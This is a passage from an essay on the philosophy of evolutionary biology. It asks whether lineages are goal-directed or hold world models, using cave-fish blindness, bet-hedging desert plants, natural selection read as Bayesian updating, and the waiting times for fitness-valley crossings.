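McShea would count a trend in the history of life as goal-directed if it really occurred, if it is persistent and plastic, and if a physical field caused it. He thinks biologists have documented only a few large trends, such as increases in body size and in levels of organisation, from single cells to multicellular organisms to colonies. According to *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, McShea argued in 1991 that there was almost no empirical evidence for a trend towards complexity.

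Selection is the clearest cause McShea accepts. As oxygen built up in the atmosphere from about 2.5 billion years ago, most microbial lineages became more tolerant of it, which he attributes to one planet-wide field acting for more than 500 million years. He also accepts mutation biases. In the virus that causes COVID-19, for example, mutations replace other letters of the genetic code with U more often than chance would. U becomes more common until selection against damaged viruses balances the bias, and a virus with too little U moves back towards that balance. More speculatively, he includes trends driven by energy from the sun, assuming that nested ecological fields organise them much as nested fields organise an embryo's growth.

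McShea excludes trends that arise by chance. Body size might rise because food is plentiful, rise again because of predators, fall in a famine and rise once more as the climate cools, and no single field would have caused the pattern. He also excludes trends that follow from mathematics alone. A population can't have less than zero variation, so one that starts uniform can only stay uniform or become more varied, and nothing physical enforces that limit.

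But McShea does call a very similar trend in size goal-directed. If the first birds were about as small as a bird can be, later species could only be the same size or larger, and the average would rise even if being large brought no advantage. He calls this trend goal-directed because the limit is physical, since smaller birds would not survive. The two trends could follow the same course, so McShea has to distinguish them by their causes. It is also doubtful that the bird trend passes the test of persistence, because if a species well above the limit happened to shrink a little, nothing would push it back up.

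### Basins and targets

Alex Flint, who proposed the spreading species as a test case, arrived at a similar idea without using fields. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint's test, which billiard balls fail and trees pass, is whether a system tends to move from many starting configurations (the basin of attraction) to a few final ones (the target set). Flint calls anything that passes an optimising system. The first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it only keeps the water where it already is.

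In a review posted under the essay, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the definition doesn't need its separate condition about recovering from disturbances, since a push that leaves the system inside its basin just gives it a new starting point. McShea's two marks overlap in the same way, at least when the disturbance changes only a thing's position. A bacterium knocked sideways by a current is in the same situation as one that has just arrived at that spot.

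A commenter passed on a colleague's attempt to fit natural selection into the definition. The colleague took the basin to be all arrangements of matter on a planet that count as living, and the target to be those in which the types and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. For example, if a predator becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey, it dies out too, and the remaining animals are in balance. Many different balances are possible, so the colleague thought it wrong to say that natural selection had optimised for intelligence. In the colleague's view, life had reached one of these balances, and it happened to include intelligence. But the return to balance doesn't require natural selection, because predators that didn't evolve would also starve once they had eaten all their prey.

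The colleague also noticed that an observer can make some non-optimising systems count as optimising by defining the basin differently. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues more generally that whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour can depend on exactly what one defines as the agent.

Another commenter objected that no closed physical system can meet Flint's definition, because entropy (roughly, the number of microscopic arrangements open to a system) tends to increase. Fungal spores sealed in a box with soil and air will grow into mushrooms, but the atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways as grown mushrooms than as soil with its nutrients intact, so the target set is larger than the basin. Flint had already suggested in the essay that the definition could be repaired by assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit.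 A reply in the comments added that the system also needs somewhere to get rid of entropy. If 1,024 equally likely starting states all lead to a single end state, at least ten bits have to leave the system. Samengo likewise holds that information about the initial conditions must pass to something outside the agent's boundaries, so goal-directed behaviour broadly requires metabolism, even in things that aren't alive.

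This is not a problem for a lineage, since its members eat, give off heat and die. But the objection does mean that anyone using Flint's definition, which is worded for closed systems, has to apply it to part of an open system and choose which part.

### Blind fish

Cave animals are a better test of both accounts than the rails. Blindness has evolved repeatedly in caves, and Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues put the number of blind cave species at nearly a thousand in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (2017). Among fish alone, *Genetic differentiation between cave and surface-dwelling populations of Garra barreimiae* counts about 86 species from 18 families with the typical modifications, such as reduced eyes and pigment, though some cave fish lack them. The best-studied species, the Mexican tetra (*Astyanax mexicanus*), has a sighted form in surface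 waters and a blind form in caves. Jeffery puts the number of known cave populations at more than 30 in *Astyanax surface and cave fish morphs* (2020). These probably represent fewer than 30 separate trials, since *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* infers only two independent origins from the damaged genes that the populations share. The 18 families are therefore much stronger evidence of plasticity than the tetra populations.

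In McShea's terms, the dark cave is a field that directs a population of fish towards blindness. Flint would treat blind populations as the target set and ask how large the basin around it is. Work on a small crustacean, *Gammarus minus*, supports the idea that the surroundings set the direction. *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint* describes how Jones and colleagues compared animals that had paired with a mate with mature ones that had not. They found that selection favoured smaller eyes in caves and larger eyes in springs.

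For a blind population, the natural disturbance is the arrival of sighted fish from the surface. Cartwright and colleagues modelled this with one gene that has a sight variant and a blindness variant. In each generation, blind fish survive better by some percentage, then fish from the surface join the population and make up a fraction of its adults, and then a few sight variants mutate into blindness variants.

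Suppose a fish needs two copies of the blindness variant to be blind. Suppose also that one adult in a hundred is an immigrant, the variant makes up 1 per cent of the gene copies at the surface, and one sight variant in a million mutates. If blind fish have a 10 per cent advantage, the model's equations have three resting points, at which the blindness variant makes up about 1, 10 and 88 per cent of the gene copies in the cave. The middle one is unstable, so a population that starts above it rises to 88 per cent and one that starts below it falls to 1. A new cave population would start near 1 per cent, as its ancestors did, and remain sighted, because almost every fish with the rare variant has only one copy and can see. If the advantage is 30 per cent, the two lower resting points disappear and the population goes from 1 per cent to about 96.

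So a cave can favour blindness even if not every population in it is evolving towards blindness. In the first case, the boundary of the basin of attraction is at 10 per cent. Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blind *Astyanax* needed an advantage of at least 0.5 per cent, and perhaps as much as 50 per cent, for blindness to evolve despite immigration.

The model also suggests an experiment. Biologists have long disagreed about whether selection removes the eyes or mutations accumulate once eyes no longer matter. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) ask whether this is a false dichotomy in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*. In a completely isolated cave, the model population becomes blind either way. Suppose someone adds sighted fish to a blind population once, until a tenth of the gene copies are sight variants, and lets no more in. If blind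 fish have a 10 per cent advantage, the sight variants' share halves in about nine generations. With mutation alone, halving takes nearly 700,000 generations. A prompt return to blindness would be good evidence that selection keeps the population blind. Failure to return would count against this, because without immigration the model has no lower resting point where the population could get stuck.

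Something like this experiment is happening naturally in the cave El Sótano del Toro, where the resident fish interbreed extensively with surface fish. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* reports that the degree of eye loss there correlates with the number of damaged variants in six genes. These data describe the disturbed population at only one point in time, so biologists would have to follow it over generations to see whether it is returning to its earlier state.

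Even if the lineage promptly returned to blindness, we wouldn't know what it was directed at. Eyes take a lot of energy to build and maintain, so selection may act against the eyes themselves. But a developmental signal that improves the fish's feeding structures also makes eye tissue degenerate, and *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* links eye loss to selection for a useful behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, biologists could disturb the lineage differently, by breeding fish that have both the better feeding structures and working eyes. In a cave, their descendants should lose the eyes again if the energy eyes use drove the original loss, and keep them much longer if blindness was only a by-product.

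### Does Darwinism rule out a goal?

Samir Okasha thinks this kind of ambiguity is a serious problem for any attempt to define goals by behaviour. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), he argues that what a process does is usually compatible with many different goals. It is also hard to define goals by behaviour without counting a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed, and hard to explain in behavioural terms how a salmon can be heading for its home stream when the stream has dried up.

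Okasha also states the orthodox view that Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that evolution is "in any sense goal-directed", even though the organisms it produces can be. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the purposiveness of organisms, to distinguish it from discredited forms of teleology, such as the idea that evolution unfolds according to a plan. Ernst Mayr, also a biologist, called a process teleonomic if an evolved program, written mainly in DNA, guides it to an endpoint. The salmon's journey is teleonomic by that definition, but a lineage's path to blindness is not, because no program for it existed beforehand.

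Okasha doubts that genomes are programs, because genes respond so much to circumstances, but agrees with Mayr that we should look inside a system for what makes it goal-directed. Okasha suggests that the most promising feature common to goal-directed things is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. A system might compare this state with its actual condition and act to reduce the difference. If goal-directed things share no such feature, people may be projecting goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that even young children tend to see purposes where there are none.

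The fish lineage has no inner state of this kind. No gene represents eyelessness as a goal, and nothing compares the present population with that goal. Some philosophers have argued that genes represent the bodies they help to build. On that view, a tadpole's genome would represent a frog, but the frog would be a goal of the tadpole's development, not of its lineage. *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013) argues that basic Darwinian evolution has only an "as if" goal, which becomes genuine when organisms contain an estimate of their own fitness and use it in a feedback loop. Even then, the organisms are the only part of the evolutionary process that has the goal.

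Much of this dispute is about the word "goal". Two people could disagree about whether the cave fish are heading for blindness and still agree about everything that will happen in the cave. McShea agrees with Okasha that no plan or intention has guided any lineage, and denies that bacteria, mammals or people were inevitable. He also accepts that his account restates natural selection in other terms, but says he wants to show that selection has the same structure as other goal-directed systems. Babcock and McShea call the marble in the bowl minimally goal-directed, and treat the sloping bank that returns rain to a lake as a field, which many people will find too generous. They also dismiss "teleonomy" as a cosmetic cover-up for "teleology".

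Okasha could still disagree with McShea and Babcock about whether goal-directed things have enough in common to share a name. Okasha points out that understanding how a tadpole becomes a frog tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. McShea and Babcock hypothesize that a shared structure, a small thing inside a large field, explains both. The cave fish don't settle the question, because population genetics already predicts how they will respond to immigrants, and the word "field" adds nothing to that prediction.

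### Short of agency

McShea regards agency as an elaboration of goal-directedness, found in things, such as organisms, that contain fields within fields and can direct their own parts. He doesn't claim that a lineage is an agent. *What does it mean to be an agent?* also treats the ability to pursue a goal state despite disturbances as a necessary part of an account of agency, along with an internal organisation that makes the corrections.

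Kosoy's review of Flint's essay describes agency as optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria that spread an infection and runaway global warming would both be optimising systems by Flint's definition, but Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to put them in the same category as agents. A fish lineage goes blind in a cave and keeps its sight in a river, so it doesn't steer both worlds towards one outcome. Selection does not reliably maximise fitness, so we can't easily count being well adapted to either place as that outcome.

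The lineage's target also lies outside it. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it just as good at getting there. For example, changing a few memory cells in a robot carrying a vase can make it take the vase to another room. No such change exists for a ball in a valley, and the simplest way to give a cave population a new target is to change the cave. If part of the roof fell in and let in daylight and predators, selection might begin to favour sight. Nothing in the population would resist the change to stay blind, whereas a person who wanted to live in the dark would try to block the hole.

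## Does a lineage contain a model of the world its ancestors lived in?

The genomes of cave fish might represent the cave, even though nothing in the lineage represents blindness as a goal. An agent needs knowledge as well as goals, and it is easier to argue that evolution has knowledge. The biologist Richard Dawkins makes that argument in *The Genetic Book of the Dead* (2024).

### A record of past environments

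The horned lizard of the Mojave Desert has skin that looks like sand and small stones, so a zoologist who knew nothing about its home could work out what the ground there used to look like. Dawkins thinks that every other part of the lizard, down to the chemistry of its liver, also contains a description of the places where its ancestors survived, though scientists cannot yet read most of it. He calls an animal, together with its genome, an archive of past environments, a prediction that the future will resemble them, and a model that the animal uses "to, in effect, predict the future".

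The description is inherently out of date. A lizard that wanders onto a golf green keeps its desert skin, and a bird of prey will soon catch it. Newer environments partly overwrite the record of older ones, and Dawkins suggested in Edge's *What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known?* (2017) that recent ones count for more. In a passage that Skeptic magazine quotes, he treats each genome as a sample from its species' gene pool, and the pool as a description of the environments that shaped it. If that is right, the description belongs more to the lineage than to any individual.

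Genomes carry some information about environments. Peck and Waxman (2025) point out in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that cacti are more likely to be found in dry places, so a cactus suggests that a place is dry. The amount of information is much harder to determine. A simple method counts the positions in the DNA where selection weeds out changes and assigns two bits to each, enough to specify one of the four DNA letters. At least 7 per cent of the human genome qualifies, which comes to about 49 megabytes, or the text of some 80 books.

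Peck and Waxman use the NK model, a standard simulation, to show how misleading this count can be. A population of identical organisms starts with a random genome and adopts beneficial mutations one at a time until every possible single change would lower fitness. If the effect of each site depends on all the others, a population whose genome has 5 million sites stops after only about 17 mutations. Selection then opposes a change at every site, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all the letters are still the random ones the genome started with. Selection can preserve a letter because it works well with the other letters, even if it reflects nothing about the environment.

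Even a rich record needn't be a model. The rings of a tree record wet and dry years, but the tree makes no use of the record. The lizard's skin does help it, but only to hide on stony ground. Dawkins's examples of models are more versatile. A contour map helps people find their way wherever they want to go, and forecasters run a computer model of the weather forward to predict what will happen. He also allows a looser sense in which two systems are models of each other if they obey the same equation, as a pendulum and an electronic oscillator can.

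Dawkins's frog falls in between. Its eye mostly signals small moving objects to the brain, and a signal typically sets off a fixed sequence in which the frog turns, hops closer and shoots out its tongue. Dawkins says this wiring embodies a prediction that the tongue will hit food, but also that a frog doesn't model a scene as we would understand the word. The frog has what we can call an adapted policy, a rule for responding to circumstances that suits the environment. The rule is also a record, since anyone who knew it could infer that small moving things near frogs are often edible. But the frog can't separate its information about flies from the instruction to eat them, whereas the information in a map isn't tied to one purpose and is equally useful for reaching a town or fleeing it.

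### Selection as Bayesian updating

Another argument for attributing knowledge to a lineage starts from the frequency rule, p′ = p × W₁ / W̄, because the standard rule for learning from evidence has the same form. Suppose a doctor is considering several possible diagnoses and gets a test result. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each diagnosis H in the light of the evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

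P(H) is the prior, the probability of the diagnosis before the test. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this result if the diagnosis is correct. P(E) is the average likelihood over all the diagnoses, weighted by their priors, and P(H | E) is called the posterior. In 2009 Harper and Shalizi independently noticed the match with natural selection. A type's share of the population corresponds to the prior, its fitness to the likelihood, mean fitness to P(E), and its share of the next generation to the posterior. With three types, the calculation goes like this:

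| Type | Share now | Fitness | Share × fitness | Share in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 1.9, the mean fitness, and dividing each product by 1.9 gives the last column. A doctor who began with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three diagnoses would end up with the same figures if the test result was twice as likely under the second diagnosis as under the first, and four times as likely under the third. (A likelihood can't be greater than 1, but only the ratios matter, so 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would do.) After another generation, or another identical test result, the figures would be 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65.

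In *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, Campbell (2016) concludes that natural selection is Bayesian inference because any process that involves a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition. In Campbell's account, selection also has a model of the world, which it revises when the outcome is surprising.

This definition is too broad. If somebody put £50, £30 and £20 into three accounts that multiplied deposits by 1, 2 and 4 each year, the accounts' shares of the money would follow the table exactly, but the accounts wouldn't be learning anything. Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the frequency rule describes any proportional growth expressed as shares. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* argues only that Bayesian updating follows the equation biologists use for selection,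 not the reverse.

A diagnosis of measles is a claim about the patient, so a doctor can use it to work out how likely a test result is. Type C isn't a claim about anything, though we can treat it as the hypothesis that C does well here. Even then, the change in shares over two generations shows only that C leaves more offspring than A or B. The shares would be the same whether C resisted drought, digested a new food or exploited its neighbours.

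If C exploits its neighbours, even the match with Bayes' rule is imperfect. A doctor's confidence that a patient has measles doesn't affect the test results, but an exploiter's fitness usually depends on how common exploiters are. For this reason Harper treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the frequency rule, as does Akyıldız in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017). Harper also proves that when a population is close to a stable mixture of types, one that similar mixtures cannot displace, a measure of its distance from that mixture shrinks in every generation. This resembles a learner getting closer to the truth, except that the "truth" here is a mixture determined by competition between the types, and it may not correspond to anything outside the population.

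Mutation causes a further difficulty. Iacovacci reports that, according to Akyıldız, selection and mutation together cannot be written as a Bayesian update and instead correspond to the prediction step of a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes something unseen that changes by chance between observations, such as the position of a drifting ship. Someone tracking the ship first spreads out the probabilities to allow for drift, which is the prediction step, and then applies Bayes' rule to the next sighting. This seems less damaging than Iacovacci suggests, because we can treat mutation as the prediction step and selection as the update. A population with mutation would then resemble a learner who allows for the possibility that the best type will change. But a good tracker spreads the probabilities according to how ships drift, and nothing guarantees that mutations match how environments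 change, even if selection can partly bias which new variants arise.

Iacovacci prefers to see each mutation as a natural experiment. The parent is the control, the mutant offspring is the treated subject, and selection keeps the mutations that do not reduce fitness. Iacovacci works out the account for asexual organisms in an unchanging environment and assumes that one individual's fitness does not depend on the others. This account fits mutation better than the Bayesian one does. But these experiments test how a change in the genome affects fitness, so the population would again gain information about its variants, and only indirectly about the environment.

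Even a learner who actually uses Bayes' rule can succeed without an accurate picture of the world. Shalizi describes a source of 0s and 1s in which every unbroken run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, and a learner whose hypotheses all allow runs of any length. With enough data, the learner predicts as well as somebody who knows the source, but never learns that the sequence 010 cannot occur. A lineage could likewise become very well adapted to its environment without containing anything that matches how the environment works.

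### Betting on rain

Some variants do correspond to claims about the environment, and desert plants are close to an example. A desert annual has one chance to reproduce once it germinates, and in many years there isn't enough rain. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) explain in *The fitness value of information* that these plants cope by spreading germination over several years. The seeds that sprout in a drought die, but others remain in the ground. This is bet-hedging, which means producing a mix of types so that some survive whichever environment comes.

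In a simplified version, each year is wet with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise dry, and the weather is the same for every plant. Seeds come in two types. Wet types survive only in wet years and dry types only in dry years, and each survivor leaves four offspring. If a share x of a genotype's seeds are wet types, its numbers multiply by 4x in a wet year and by 4(1 − x) in a dry one. Growth compounds from year to year, so success in the long run depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers:

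g(x) = 0.7 ln 4x + 0.3 ln 4(1 − x)

| Share of wet types | Multiplier in a wet year | Multiplier in a dry year | Average multiplier | Long-run log growth | Shortfall from the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.32 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.64 | 0.622 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 | 2.80 | extinction | – |

A genotype that produced only wet types would have the highest average multiplier but would die out in the first dry year. The best mix in the long run is 70 per cent wet types, the same as the probability of a wet year. Over a century with 70 wet years, a genotype with this mix ends up about 3,700 times as numerous as one with a 50 per cent mix, if the two start in equal numbers.

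The shortfall in the last column has an exact meaning. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the weather with the mix:

D = 0.7 ln (0.7 / x) + 0.3 ln (0.3 / (1 − x))

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues show that when the wrong type always dies, a lineage's growth rate is the rate it would achieve with perfect foresight, minus both the entropy of the environment and this divergence. Entropy measures how uncertain the next outcome is to somebody who knows the odds. In the example, perfect foresight would give a rate of ln 4, or 1.386, and the entropy is 0.611, so the best mix grows at 0.775. A seed that could detect the coming weather would gain the missing 0.611, which no change in the mix could provide.

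The mathematics comes from gambling. *Schooled by Selection* (2005), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, traces the connection to J. L. Kelly, who showed in the 1950s that the entropy of a sequence of bets limits how fast a gambler's wealth can grow. The post also describes a study by Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler of organisms that switch at random between types in a changing environment. The best switching rates mimic the statistics of the environmental changes, and the wrong rates carry a penalty proportional to a divergence of the same kind. When the environment changes rarely, random switching can do better than sensing the changes and responding to them, because sensors are themselves a burden on the organism.

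With bet-hedging, the genotypes in the Bayes identity also act as hypotheses about the world. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of three genotypes, whose mixes are 50, 70 and 90 per cent wet types. A genotype with a fraction x of wet types has fitness proportional to x in a wet year and to 1 − x in a dry year. A forecaster who put the chance of a wet year at x would give those same probabilities to wet and dry years. After seven wet years and three dry ones, in any order, the genotypes make up 27, 60 and 13 per cent of the population. A statistician who began with equal confidence in the three forecasts would assign them the same probabilities after watching those ten years. The genotype frequencies therefore seem as close to a belief about rain as a lineage could have without a brain.

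But this result depends on the wrong type always dying, in which case the size of the rewards has no effect on the best mix. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give an example in which the right type leaves 7 offspring in one environment and 3.5 in the other, and the best mix still matches the probabilities of the two environments. In another of their examples, the wrong type survives. One type leaves 5 offspring in the first environment and 1 in the second, and the other type leaves 1 and 3. If the first environment has a probability of 0.7, the mix with the highest long-run growth is 97.5 per cent of the first type. Once that probability passes 5/7, or about 0.71, the best mix is 100 per cent of the first type. So the mix generally depends on both the probabilities and the rewards, and nobody could work out the probabilities from the mix without knowing the rewards.

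*Information and fitness in two-state systems* lists experimental evidence of bet-hedging in a virus that infects bacteria, in the way bacteria produce their flagella, and in bacterial persistence, where a few slow-growing cells survive antibiotics that kill the rest. However, according to *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, researchers often call any variation in a trait bet-hedging without checking that it makes a genotype's fitness steadier while lowering its average. The 70 per cent mix does count as bet-hedging compared with the 90 per cent mix, because its average multiplier is lower but it does much better in dry years.

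### How much selection can record

A lineage can hold only as much information as selection can put into its genomes and protect from mutation. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1960) made an early estimate that a lineage gains about 0.29 bits per generation, based on the fitness that a population loses while selection replaces one gene variant with another. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance, and estimated that higher animals might have gained around 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

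The real limit is much higher, as Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, have proved. They compare the genomes that evolve under selection with those that would evolve by mutation and chance alone, and count the difference as information. If selection settles n letters of the DNA and leaves the rest random, the genome contains 2n bits. The average gain per generation cannot exceed

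k × N × C

where N is the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. For asexual species k is 1, and for sexual species it is 2 if selection acts on both parents. This limit is about N times Kimura's, but a population gets near it only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection wastes much of its effect on how a variant spreads, when only the final outcome counts as information. In the extreme case only carriers of a new variant reproduce, and the variant takes over in a single generation, at a far higher cost per bit than if selection had merely improved its chances.

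For a sexual species with an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, and selection may have changed direction and undone earlier gains.

Selection also has to maintain the information, because mutation keeps degrading it. One simulation had 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each, and every gene had a better and a worse variant. Without selection, an organism would have the better variant of about 500 genes. Selection raised that number enough to maintain 88 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per gene. Looking at only a few of those genes would reveal little sign of selection, though its effect on the whole organism was large. When mutation is rare, weak selection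 can maintain roughly N times as much information as strong selection for the same variation in fitness, where N is the number of organisms in the population. The simulated organisms shuffled their genes freely when they reproduced, and they would have maintained less information without shuffling.

These are limits on how far selection shapes genomes, and only part of that shaping reflects the outside world. By this measure, genomes gain information when a cheater spreads and ruins its population, just as they do when a gene for drought resistance spreads.

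### Who or what uses the record?

A world model in Wentworth's sense must answer queries from a search process, which the lineage of desert plants cannot make its mix of types do. Suppose the lineage has settled on 70 per cent wet types because the wrong type always dies. The rewards then change to those of the example in which the wrong type survives, while the chance of a wet year stays at 0.7. An agent that knew this chance and learned of the new rewards could calculate at once that it should switch to 97.5 per cent wet types. The lineage has to get there more slowly, as plants with other mixes multiply. Its old mix equalled the probability needed for the calculation, but that mix is an adapted policy, and the lineage has no way to extract the probability and reuse it.

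A defender can reply that many genomes do contain answers to questions, because they specify different bodies or behaviour for different conditions. For example, a seed might become less likely to germinate when a cue predicts drought. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues show that the most a lineage can gain from such a cue is the amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. A genotype that uses a cue well therefore has a separate answer for each state of the cue. But selection can refine these answers only for conditions that ancestors met often enough, which is why the desert lizard has no answer for a golf green. For other conditions, the lineage has only trial and error, like Flint's computer without a predictor. Theorems that capable agents must contain world models could help the defender only if somebody first showed that a lineage was capable in the sense they require.

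Genetic information also decays when selection stops maintaining it, even if the environment it evolved in hasn't changed. The genes for eyes deteriorate in cave fish although the river outside is still sunlit. Any one gene decays slowly, but if sight depended on a hundred genes that each mutated at the rate in the cave-fish model, about half of all genomes would have at least one of them damaged after 7,000 generations.

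A model can lose information and still be a model. People forget things they don't use, and a computer's main memory loses its contents unless the machine keeps refreshing them. Losing information about an environment that no longer exists can even be an advantage. However, a lineage loses information when that information stops affecting reproduction, whether or not it is still true. We would expect this of an adapted policy, which contains facts only in the form of responses that help the lineage reproduce.

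Somebody could accept that the genome contains a model and still deny that the model belongs to evolution. In Dawkins's account, the animal uses the model. The lizard hides by means of its skin, and its survival depends on whether a hawk sees it, not on natural selection consulting its genome. Dawkins also describes gulls whose brains track the gusts along a cliff from moment to moment and adjust their wings to match. This is a much better example of a model than the lizard's skin, but it is a model of today's wind and belongs to the gull.

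Bet-hedging is the best reply to this objection. No single seed uses the 70 per cent, because each seed is either a wet type or a dry type, and any one seed would have the best chance as a wet type. The proportion exists only across many seeds and is an advantage only over many years, so the lineage benefits from it in a way that no individual does. Still, the proportion has its effect through how each plant makes its seeds, and selection sorts genotypes without using it.

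The evolutionary process does use the record in one way, because new variants arise by altering existing genomes. Each generation therefore starts from designs that have already worked. This determines which variants selection acts on, but it doesn't predict which of them will succeed.

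## What kind of search is natural selection, and how does it differ from planning?

Nothing in a lineage predicts which new variants will succeed, so each one has to be tried out in a living organism. Suppose a bacterium miscopies one letter of its DNA as it divides. The daughter cell with the new letter then competes with other cells in its pond or gut. If it leaves more descendants than its rivals, the letter becomes more common. If it dies without dividing, the letter disappears and leaves no record of the failure, so the same harmful mutation can arise and fail thousands of times.

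In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell (not the Campbell who equated selection with Bayesian inference) named this pattern "blind variation and selective retention". "Blind" means that a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. Some DNA letters still change more often than others, and these biases can themselves evolve. Campbell thought that creative thinking follows the same pattern, with ideas as the variants, and that senses such as sight let an animal replace laborious trials with easier ones. For example, an animal that can see a gap in a hedge doesn't have to push along the whole hedge to find it.

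In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a series of creatures that test their options in different ways. A Darwinian creature has fixed behaviour and survives only if that behaviour works. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries different actions and repeats those that bring a reward, which works well unless an early mistake kills it. A Popperian creature screens possible actions mentally and discards the worst before acting. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles and fish as Popperian.

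Screening helps only if its predictions usually match what would happen in the real world. Dennett concludes that a Popperian creature needs an inner environment that holds a lot of information about the outer one. Planning is the kind of search that judges candidates by their predicted consequences before trying any of them, whereas natural selection works on their actual consequences.

We may not be able to tell from a finished product which kind of process made it. Dennett imagines a child who copies a weaverbird's nest, weaving in the same pieces of grass in the same order. On film, the two would seem to be doing the same thing. But the bird apparently runs through special-purpose routines, each with only the information it needs, and the processes in the child's brain may be very different. Likewise, we can infer little about how an eye arose from the fact that it looks planned.

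The computer scientist John Holland, whom Dennett quotes, gives two advantages of having an internal model. A system with a model can avoid irreversible disasters, such as stepping off a cliff. It can also make "stage-setting" moves, which bring little benefit now but prepare for a much better move later, as when a chess player gives up a pawn to win a queen. We can use population genetics to see what a lineage loses by being unable to make such moves.

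### The price of having no foresight

In a hypothetical asexual population that stays at one million, each DNA site has a 10⁻⁸ chance of mutating at each birth. One particular mutation would raise fitness by 20 per cent. It arises 10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01 times per generation, or once in 100 generations on average.

Even a useful mutation often dies out by bad luck while it is rare. Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events, with an average of 1 for ordinary organisms and 1.2 for mutants. Let x be the chance that a new mutant's line eventually dies out. If the mutant has k offspring, all k of their lines must die out, which has a chance of xᵏ. Averaging this over the possible values of k gives

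x = e^(1.2(x − 1))

Bürger (2026) describes the general method for this calculation in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*. The solution below 1 is 0.686, so a new mutant has about a 31 per cent chance of founding a lasting line. Successful mutants therefore appear at a rate of 0.01 × 0.314 = 0.00314 per generation, and the average wait for one is about 320 generations. Its descendants then need roughly 150 more generations to take over.

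Now suppose the same gain requires two mutations, and an organism with only the first is 5 per cent less fit than normal. This harmful mutation still arises once in 100 generations. Its line shrinks by an average of 5 per cent per generation, so it contains an average of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 organisms before dying out. Each has one chance in 100 million of gaining the second mutation. Double mutants therefore appear 0.01 × 20 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ times per generation. Since 31 per cent of them succeed, the average wait is about 1.6 billion generations. At one generation a day, that is more than four million years, compared with less than a year when a single mutation is enough.

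A breeder who knew what the two mutations do together would have a reason to keep the harmful one, and could get much better results from the same supply of mutations. The harmful mutation would turn up after about 100 generations. The breeder would then breed only from the organisms carrying it until the whole population had it, and wait another 100 generations or so for the second mutation. The whole process would take a little over 200 generations.

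The ratio between the two waits is 5 million, which is the intermediate's disadvantage divided by the mutation rate. It doesn't depend on the exact chance that a successful type survives its early generations. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, approximate this chance as twice the advantage, which would change the longer wait to 1.25 billion generations. But other assumptions matter a great deal:

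| Assumption about the two-mutation route | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 billion |
| Either mutation can come first, at the same cost | 800 million |
| The population is ten million | 160 million |
| 1,000 different pairs would give the same gain | 1.6 million |
| The mutation rate is 10⁻⁵, as in some viruses | 1,600 |

The wait also falls steeply if the intermediate is almost harmless. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, show that a neutral mutant's line occasionally grows large by luck, which gives the second mutation many more chances to occur. Their formula puts the wait for a neutral intermediate in our population at about 2.2 million generations. (For the harmful one it gives 2.5 billion, because their model has a lower chance of early survival.) They mention two cases where single mutations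 may not have been enough: the evolution of citrate use in the bacterium *E. coli*, and pathogens that need several mutations to escape an immune response.

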